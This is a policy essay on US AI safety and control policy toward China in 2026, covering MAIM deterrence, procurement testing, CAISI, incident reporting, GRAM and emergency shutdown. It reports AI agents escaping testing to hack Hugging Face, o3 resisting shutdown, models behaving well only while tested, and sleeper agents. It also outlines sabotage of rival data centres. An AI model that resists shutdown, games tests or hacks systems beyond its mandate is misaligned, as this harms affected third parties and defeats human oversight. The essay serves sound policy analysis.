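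Arbel and Tokson want the United States to supply the most capable, safest and most reliable AI instead of racing. Rosenblatt wants nearly the same thing, but Arbel and Tokson refuse to present it as a contest because they think talk of a race helps to cause one. When one country invests in AI out of fear, the other sees a threat and invests too, which seems to confirm the first country's fear.

A contest over control could have the same effect. Rosenblatt's June article calls alignment "the new space race" and promises the winner an AI that fights for its interests "with mechanical precision and superhuman capability". A Chinese official who read that would reasonably think of a weapons programme. The article is also hard to reconcile with Rosenblatt's advice to Trump after the 2024 election to avoid moves that would make China see AI as a zero-sum race.

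Thorbecke is more relaxed, though she also dislikes the language of races. If the two countries insist on competing, she writes, there are worse contests than seeing who can tame AI first. The effect of such a contest probably depends on the prize. If Tencent publishes outside tests because American companies do, and Alibaba then tries to publish better ones, everyone can read the results. If the prize is a secret method that makes one country's armed forces dominant, a contest over control isn't much safer than one over capability.

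Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing for AGI: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. Their account of the risk of war goes beyond the control argument's usual concerns. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis believing that they would win. One side may already have secretly hacked the other. A government that feared it was falling behind might also let AI help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a step for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

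They also warn that success could make people careless. Governments that had aligned one generation of AI might assume the next would be just as safe, much as decades without nuclear war have encouraged the belief that deterrence will always work. This is an objection to treating control as something a country wins once, because the country would have to secure it again with each new generation of models.

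It also matters who would hold the control. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly because he feared that superintelligence could make Chinese totalitarianism permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* raised too. Rosenblatt writes of "the nation" that learns to maintain alignment, but the AI's instructions would come from the president, a general or a company's chief executive. An advocate of the control argument therefore has to address the courts, Congress and the chain of command as well as China.

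### Does the competitive case persuade officials?

Advocates of the control argument can reply that presenting safety as a contest works politically. Officials who dismiss appeals to caution may pay for alignment if they believe it will help the United States beat China. If that's true, it's a good reason to accept some of the risks of race language.

The best evidence that the competitive case has influenced policy is the Action Plan's paragraph on control, which appeared seven weeks after Rosenblatt's June article. But IFP had already proposed similar research, so the paragraph can't be credited to Rosenblatt's article alone, and it came with no funding. It also doesn't show that the competitive case worked better than another argument would have.

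FDD, which is hawkish on China, called for stronger federal oversight in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and its article opens with that attack. Real incidents may therefore have persuaded people on the national-security right more than arguments about competition did. FDD is also a think tank, so its call does not show that the government shares its view.

The premise that the United States is in an AI race with China can also lead officials to put speed ahead of safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Hegseth, who said that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth already accepts that there is a contest with China, so telling an official like him that AI is a race only strengthens that belief. To change his mind, an advocate of safety would have to show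 that imperfect alignment loses races, for example by pointing to a weapon that failed or a model that a company had to withdraw.

### Why success could also invite an attack

The most serious difficulty for the control argument is that rivals have reason to fear a state that controls a powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a state that tries to dominate the others through AI. Losing control of its system would endanger every country, and keeping control of a powerful enough one would let the state impose its will on its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect. Schmidt and Wang had earlier been among the best-known Americans urging the country to win the AI race.

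"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, which would be hard to tell from bad luck. After that it could openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it or threaten other targets.

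Defending against all this would be difficult. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. An insider could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each great power to recognise this and give up on dominance. Superintelligence would then arrive later, leaving more time to make it safe.

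An example with invented numbers shows how much improving control would help. Suppose China expects a harm of 100 if an American superintelligence escapes control and 60 if the United States controls it and uses it to dominate China. Stopping the project by sabotage would bring China a harm of 30, including the risk of retaliation. The table gives the harm China can expect if it lets the project finish. In the second row, limits on American use that China can verify reduce the harm of American control from 60 to 20.

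| | 50% chance that control works | 95% chance that control works |
|---|---|---|
| No limits that China can check | 80 | 62 |
| Limits that China can check | 60 | 24 |

China does better by sabotaging the American project unless the Americans can both control their system and show that they won't use it for domination. Raising the chance of control from 50% to 95% isn't enough by itself, and neither are limits on how the Americans use the system.

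This is a problem for Rosenblatt's claim that solving alignment first would give the United States lasting dominance, because the prospect of that dominance gives China a reason to attack. It also makes secrecy riskier, because China can't check the limits on a system it knows nothing about.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments could build large data centres far from cities, tell one another in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance, and allow inspections that distinguish such projects from ordinary chatbots. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets. The paper also mentions joint off-switches. The two countries would share this method of control, and it would need at least as much technical work as one held by the United States alone.

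Deterrence may be weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues think. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a determined project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't risk much to prevent it. But they might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did in 1962, if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

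The theory also applies only to bids for dominance. China has no reason to bomb an American data centre just because a bank's software agents follow instructions, or because a drone returns when its operator recalls it. The objection therefore applies much less to the claim that control makes products and equipment reliable than to the claim that it will bring victory over China.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

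On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later. The two governments were due to meet again by November.

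That month Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, with talks on AI safety planned alongside. China gave the subject one line in its official account, Thorbecke reports, saying that the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Bessent added that the leaders agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

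Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar. It goes a little further than President Biden's November 2024 agreement with Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, because it also covers other military actions. But it is vaguer, since Bessent didn't say which actions count as major.

Triolo argued in 2025 that American chip policy would rule out any shared safety regime, because worldwide guardrails are impossible without China. The talks show that he overstated the point. The two leaders still discussed AI, even though Washington extended its chip controls to overseas data centres in the same month as the Shenzhen summit. The talks achieved little, as he would have expected, but that could have other causes, including distrust.

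The incident channel may be more useful than the statements. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack, and a prompt explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the American government can explain only what the company has noticed. OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so a channel between governments also depends on better monitoring inside the laboratories. American and Chinese developers could share methods for that monitoring with little effect on either country's competitive position.

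## What a government that accepted the control argument would do

Advocates of the control argument want the government to fund or require better monitoring inside the laboratories. Their other proposals range from research grants to an emergency switch for data centres. By December 2026 the government had tightened its chip controls, but most of the other proposals still existed only as bills, voluntary guidance or opinion articles.

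### Research on control

In the July 2026 essay that Hindustan Times reprinted, Rosenblatt wrote that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on alignment. He wants the government to fund ten times as many, but doesn't say what that would cost. On Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP propose a budget for CAISI that works out to about $457,000 per employee. At that rate, raising the number of alignment researchers from 300 to 3,000 would cost taxpayers about $1.2 billion a year, a twentieth of Alexander's lowest estimate for training GPT-6.

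DARPA's approach would fit a government alignment programme better than a Manhattan Project would. DARPA gives many teams money for a few years and drops the ideas that fail, while a Manhattan Project has one director, one goal and an enormous budget, which suits a problem whose solution is roughly known. The Manhattan Project's physicists had good reason to think a bomb would work if they could produce enough uranium or plutonium, but alignment researchers have no design they can trust to the same degree.

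Advocates of speed can object that companies will pay for this research themselves if it is useful. Rosenblatt and Berg reply that the government has long funded cryptography and chip security because the market did not supply what defence needed. This reply holds only if the grants go to problems that companies neglect, such as reliable shutdown, rather than to instruction-following.

DARPA's AI Forge, the closest existing programme, had not yet called for proposals in the summer of 2026.

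Fist and Khan also want DARPA and the NSF to fund verification, meaning ways for the United States and China to check how the other uses its chips without seeing its secrets. They say that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on this. They cite the precedent of Project Vela, in which DARPA, then called ARPA, developed ways to check that the Soviet Union obeyed the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. They also propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. This research would do little for American products, but without it China could not check any promise the United States made about a powerful system.

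### A purchasing requirement, from clause to effect

Rosenblatt and Berg want major Pentagon AI contracts to require suppliers to devote computing power to four problems: understanding how models reason, shutting them down reliably, removing sleeper agents and keeping a model's goals stable over long tasks. An official could check how much computing power a company had used on these problems, but that would not show that anyone could shut down the company's product.

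Rosenblatt's July 2026 essay proposes testing results instead. The government would publish a standard, keep the exam classified where necessary and guarantee to buy models that pass. His standard requires that dangerous abilities stay absent when testers attack the model. The same approach could test whether people can stop an agent, as a hypothetical contract can illustrate.

Suppose the Pentagon offers $200 million for an AI agent that orders spare parts for aircraft. The contract requires the agent to stop when an authorised operator tells it to, use only the accounts and tools on an agreed list, and not tamper with the records of its actions. To show that the agent meets these requirements, the supplier must hand over its own test results and a working copy of the agent, which government testers run in a closed environment.

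A few successful trials prove little about whether an AI agent will reliably allow shutdown. In Palisade's experiment, o3 resisted shutdown 7% of the time even after researchers told it to allow shutdown. An agent with that failure rate would still pass 20 trials in a row almost a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials in a row without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need almost 3,000.

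The contract should also allow a retake only after the supplier has repaired the agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial exam by luck. If it could take the exam ten times without any changes, its chance of passing at least once would be about 40%.

An agent that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by disguising them as ordinary work and keeping them secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, already plans something similar for ordinary performance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. But even a secret test can miss a sleeper agent, so the requirement has to continue after delivery.

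The contract could borrow a definition for that purpose. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA defined a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the definition to shape contracts. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, so the Pentagon would need a separate rule for those, or a supplier could avoid a penalty by blaming a hacker.

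Rosenblatt and Berg do not discuss what happens when an agent fails. If it fails before delivery, the Pentagon could refuse to pay until the supplier repairs it, or accept it for limited use in which a person approves every order. After a control incident, the Pentagon could suspend the agent and withhold the monthly fee until it passes a new exam. Repeated incidents would end the contract. These threats are believable only if a second supplier has qualified, because officials who depend on one company will be tempted to waive the rules.

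**How it changes other spending.** Suppose the supplier would make a $20 million profit on the contract before paying to meet the requirement. A shutdown and monitoring system would cost $25 million to develop for all its products, or $15 million for a separate military version. The table shows the supplier's profit after that cost.

| Extra profit from other customers | One system for everyone | Separate military version |
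|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

With the contract, the supplier will also sell the safer system to banks and hospitals if they will pay $15 million more for it. If they will pay only $8 million more, the supplier will build a separate version for the Pentagon and leave its other products unchanged. Without the contract, the supplier would not develop the system in either case, because revenue from other customers would not cover its cost.

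One contract also gives the Pentagon limited influence. A payment of $200 million is about 0.3% of the annualised revenue that Reuters' source gave for Anthropic, so a large developer can decline to bid. Rosenblatt's guarantee would have a wider effect because it covers federal purchases in general, but taxpayers could buy safe models that nobody wants to use. A minimum performance standard would reduce that risk.

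Advocates of speed will object that the armed forces already take too long to certify software. But several hundred automated trials need not take long, and a deadline for the testers would prevent some of the delay. The Pentagon also has less reason to resist this requirement than it had to resist Anthropic's limits on military use, because the requirement gives commanders more control over what they buy. In July 2026, seven months after his article with Berg, Rosenblatt was still calling for a purchasing guarantee.

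### CAISI as tester and adviser

These tests need competent examiners. Fist and Khan want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Under Fist and Khan's plan, CAISI would place staff inside the leading companies and pay for some of the computing power their alignment teams use. It would also write guidelines on how much risk is acceptable when AI systems do AI research, and on what a company should do when it reaches that limit.

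The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggested in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* that the government might refocus the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, on enforcing export controls. That would strengthen control over access to chips but take staff away from testing how models behave.

A centre that pays companies and works in their offices may become reluctant to criticise them. Politicians could also interfere with its findings. Fist and Khan want CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. In November 2026, former officials described a similar arrangement being set up, in which the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that the White House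 might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the closer connection might bring the centre more money and influence.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of CAISI's direct line to the White House. CAISI can advise the White House without letting it edit test results. Congress could protect the results by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its findings by a deadline, with dangerous details removed.

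By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress started asking why. Its tests of Chinese models had been some of the best public evidence of the size of the American lead, so without new reports it is harder to judge how much time the country has for safety.

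CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September. Keeping test questions classified can make cheating harder, but developers need to know the standard to design models that meet it.

### Incident reports and outside audits

The main bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. As Fist and Khan describe it, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would also cover internal models that prove able to speed up AI research substantially without being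 asked. Developers would pay to prepare the reports.

The Hugging Face attack shows why it matters when the 72-hour reporting period starts. If it had started when the attack began on 11 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 14 July, six days before the company knew its agents were probably responsible. If it had started when OpenAI found out, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring, so that companies don't have less to report because they notice less.

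Mowshowitz raised a different problem in *AI #179 Part 2*. The original bill put one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement, left CAISI out and permanently overrode state laws. If that official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only less strict state laws. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

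A broader objection from advocates of speed is that heavy regulation would protect one or two leading companies from newcomers and endanger trillions of dollars of investment, as Swanson argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*. The objection is serious for licensing, since a large company can afford lawyers that a start-up cannot. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act because, by Mowshowitz's account, the Act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. A duty to report an attack on someone else's computers would also burden companies much less than having to wait for a licence.

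In December 2026, federal reporting of this kind was voluntary. According to National Law Review, the October guidance asks companies to report control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA after making any legally required reports. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force was also reviewing how agencies learn of AI failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

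Audits raise the question of who chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select. An evaluator that reports too many faults may lose its next contract. The federation therefore proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. These evaluators would still need access to unreleased models, which companies may be reluctant to give to someone they did not choose. A law could require that access, and the evaluators could accept strict secrecy rules in return.

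### Protecting weights, laboratories and chips

A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of years of work, so Fist and Khan want the FBI, NSA and CIA to help companies defend their laboratories. Companies would watch for suspicious activity and limit what each employee can see, while the agencies would track and mislead spies. Taxpayers would pay for the agencies' work. Companies would bear most of the remaining burden, including slower research, because employees find it harder to build on work they can't see.

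Unlike export controls, such security also improves control over the AI systems themselves. Measures that stop a thief from copying weights out of a data centre make it harder for an AI agent to do the same.

Fist and Khan argue for tighter controls because the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American companies can use only about ten times as much as Chinese companies. Chinese companies narrow the gap through approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese front companies, and rented data centres. Fist and Khan think tighter controls could raise the American advantage to well over 100 times, and cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead.

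They put the present lead at about eight months and think it could exceed two years. Alexander's rule that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time gives a similar result. Another tenfold increase would add eight months, and a crackdown on distillation would add seven more, making the lead 23 months. But the distillation figure comes from the industry, which would benefit from a crackdown.

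Marsh is unsure whether such measures are good. If China is reluctant to make a deal on AI, a larger American lead might make it more willing to negotiate. If China already wants a deal, Washington might decide that its larger lead makes one unnecessary. He includes highly secure data centres among the policies he is unsure about, although he thinks they would massively reduce the risk of theft. He is more confident about a registry of the location and owner of every advanced chip. Intelligence agencies could begin it without China's help, and it would make a later agreement easier to verify.

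Chip policy had moved furthest by December 2026. The Commerce Department had closed much of the gap in controls on rented chips in November. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress, with support from House leaders of both parties, were trying to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

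But by May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China.

### An American open-weight model

Rosenblatt wants the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) separately argues that safer open models should be a national priority. He cites a British government estimate that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

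The technical basis for Rosenblatt's plan is GRAM, which AE Studio developed with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) explains how GRAM fills the removable compartments, which are small modules attached to the model's large core. When the model trains on a virology text, the developer always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module.

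A developer could also leave the dangerous texts out of training, which Roland and colleagues call data filtering. In their experiments, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering and took a fifth as much training, because it produced five versions of a model in one run while filtering needs a separate run for each. For a single open-weight model without any of the dangerous subjects, filtering also needs only one run, so GRAM loses that advantage.

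GRAM has a clearer advantage when developers have not labelled all the dangerous texts. Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data and measured how well the models predicted text on the subjects they were supposed to have lost. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and the GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Even 60% sounds high, partly because a small model learns from ordinary English much of what it needs to predict virology papers. The gap between ordinary and filtered models widened as the models grew, and GRAM followed the same pattern.

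These results fall well short of proving that a frontier model would be safe to publish:

- **Size.** The largest model had 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, or 560 times as many.
- **Attackers.** The researchers tried to restore the lost knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels. They expect partial recovery from an attacker with much more text or computing power, and anyone can attack a published model for as long as they like.
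- **Measurement.** They tested how well the models predicted text, but not whether they could help someone build a weapon.
- **Later training.** They don't know whether RLHF and similar training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

Rosenblatt answers that another technique could replace GRAM, as long as the dangerous ability stays absent under attack. That is the right standard, but it is hard to meet for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

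He also expects dangerous Chinese models to lose users once a better American model is free. Ordinary developers might switch, but a criminal who wants help with an attack would have good reason to keep the Chinese model. The plan would win users for American technology without removing the models already in circulation. It would also do little to make an agent obey, although an agent that knows less about hacking would find it harder to escape.

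Training such a model could cost billions of dollars, and federal purchases alone may not cover that if everyone else gets the model free. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering the leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, those that accept would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The companies would bear the cost, and the government would not have to choose one model to support. As of October 2026, this was still a think tank's proposal.

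### A last-resort defence

All these measures could fail. In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, an article for The Hill, Wasinger and Yang (2026) propose preparing for an AI system that threatens human survival and that its developer cannot stop. They want "one well-guarded emergency brake" in place of thousands of rules. Wasinger worked in the first Trump administration, and Yang is a Chinese dissident and former political prisoner.

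The government would combine mandatory incident reports with independent monitoring and intelligence from companies that run networks and infrastructure. It would also protect and reward whistleblowers. If these sources revealed an imminent threat to human survival and no safer option remained, the government could order a data centre to stop the dangerous computing. Operators would have to be able to shut down their own systems, because backup generators could keep a data centre running after its electricity was cut. Advanced chips would have features that confirm their location and let the authorities disable them. The United States and its allies would also be able to cut dangerous foreign systems off from their networks.

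Wasinger and Yang acknowledge that a president could abuse these powers. They would have Congress define the triggers in advance and require rapid approval by an independent body. Courts and Congress would then have to review each order, which would expire automatically. Wasinger and Yang don't expect the system to weaken the United States against China, whose AI has advanced quickly despite extensive regulation.

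Their answer on abuse is reasonable, but the technical problems are harder. They accept that a threat could unfold within hours, but OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. A shutdown order also works only if the system is still in a known place, so it cannot stop an open-weight model on thousands of private computers or an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

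A foreign hacker who gained control of the feature that disables chips could switch off American data centres. The feature might also deter foreign customers, who would have to trust Washington never to use it against them. An emergency order to a data centre's operator has neither drawback, so the government could begin with that and leave the chip feature for later.

Operators and chipmakers would probably pay for their own equipment, and taxpayers for the monitoring. In December 2026 the full system was only a proposal, but the original FRONTIER Act already included an emergency shutdown power.

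### What speed advocates could accept

The table compares the proposals on control over what AI systems do and on the American position against China.

| Measure | Does it improve control? | Does it improve the American position? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on control | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes, where unreliability limits the use of AI |
| Research on verification | Only by making agreements possible | Very little by itself |
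| Purchasing requirement | Yes, at least in military systems | Yes, if tests are quick |
| Larger CAISI | Yes, if companies act on its findings | Somewhat, by revealing faults and measuring the lead |
| Incident reports and audits | Yes | Slightly, by preventing repeated accidents |
| Security of weights | Partly | Yes |
| Export controls | No | Yes, if the best models matter most |
| American open-weight model | Very little | Yes, by winning users |
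| Emergency shutdown | In rare cases | No, and switches in chips could cost sales |

Advocates of speed could most easily accept the research money and laboratory security, because neither delays a product's release. They could also accept quick tests for military systems, whose buyers need reliability anyway, and a single national rule on incidents instead of many state laws. They disagree about export controls, since some want to sell chips to win users abroad. An American open-weight model appeals to those advocates, and the Manhattan Institute presents its version as a way to increase competition.

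Fist and Khan offer five tests that could help the two sides agree. A measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. It should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. Requiring annual approval for every hospital's AI tools would fail the second test. A larger CAISI passes more easily, provided nobody can use it to punish a political opponent or protect a favoured company.

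Some proposals would help companies build faster in return for work on controlling their AI. Rosenblatt and Berg want the government to set aside federal land for AI research and make alignment a condition of using it. For example, a company that wanted a site and a quick permit could have to install a tested shutdown system, while one that built on private land would not. If the requirement cost more than the permit saved, the developers with the most dangerous systems might build elsewhere.

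## Washington's answer, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He no longer thought this was enough. He argued that safety work also needed time to catch up, so "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

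Two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). That is a long way from a break-in at one company, but his plan would make sense on a much milder forecast too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out its three steps:

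1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its employees have. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training, and reports incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may grow without checks.
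3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately. The other two needed governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

### How much slowing the lead allows

Amodei's condition was that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which advocates of speed could accept. He therefore also wanted tighter limits on chip sales, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

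The condition is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the plan. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. But if China's pace stays the same, a four-to-eight-month lead would let American companies slow down by at most eight months before they fell behind.

The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too. Fist and Khan think tighter controls could produce a lead of more than two years, but a two-year slowdown would use up nearly all of it. Amodei's plan therefore depends on its third step, which is also the hardest to achieve.

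### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

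Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they escaped.

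Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the risks as overblown. His company would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. David Sacks, the former AI czar, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sacks thought they had selfish reasons for caution, because a company could face enormous lawsuits if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack.

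Sacks was right that a company can delay its own models, as OpenAI had just done. If liability makes companies careful, that is also a reason to leave some of the work to the courts. But his reply doesn't cover agreements between competitors, which may need the government's permission.

Reporters asked Trump about the essay on 13 September, while he was in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also suggested winning would help with the risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

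The next day he wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needed was a strong and smart president. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He meant the president's power over companies, which is different from control over what AI systems do. That power can help control AI systems, since a president can order a company to switch a model off. But somebody first has to notice that the model is misbehaving, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

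House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and thought companies should take the lead in making AI safer. He told CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei had already conceded in his condition that the lead matters, but he wanted to use some of it for safety, while Trump and Johnson wanted to keep it.

### The White House Accord

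On 29 September, 17 days after the essay appeared, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
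- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

These promises are about controlling what AI systems do. The signatories also wrote that companies should develop AI safely "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which is close to the control argument's third premise. Huang made the same point at the signing, saying "safety is how trust is earned".

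The Accord adopts much less of Amodei's plan than its timing might suggest.

| Amodei's plan | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no common testing method |
| Common standards and limits on the pace of progress | Regular meetings on standards, but no limit on pace |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Nothing comparable, since only American companies signed |

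Trump was openly reluctant about the third step. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that he said on the day of the signing that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. But the two governments had announced a dialogue on the subject four days earlier.

### Can a voluntary promise work?

By then, Democrats and Republicans in Congress had responded to the warnings about AI with calls for more action. For anyone who wants a law, the main objection to the Accord is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The government doesn't appoint the auditors either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies have promised to fix any controls that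 an auditor finds don't work, but no outsider can force them to.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. The Accord's best answer is the board committee, whose members would hear about the problem without depending on those executives, but they would still be directors of a company that loses money when it delays a product.

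The best argument for a voluntary accord is that it takes effect sooner than a law. Amodei wrote that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". The slow pace in Congress supports him, since the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors had still not agreed on its text in November.

However, companies may be slow to keep a promise they signed quickly, and a voluntary accord can also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". The text is compatible with either view, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

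Publication would make the promises easier to check. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the government's own voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The coalition thanked the administration for its efforts but objected to a confidential process. The same objection would apply to audits under the Accord if customers and Congress never saw the results.

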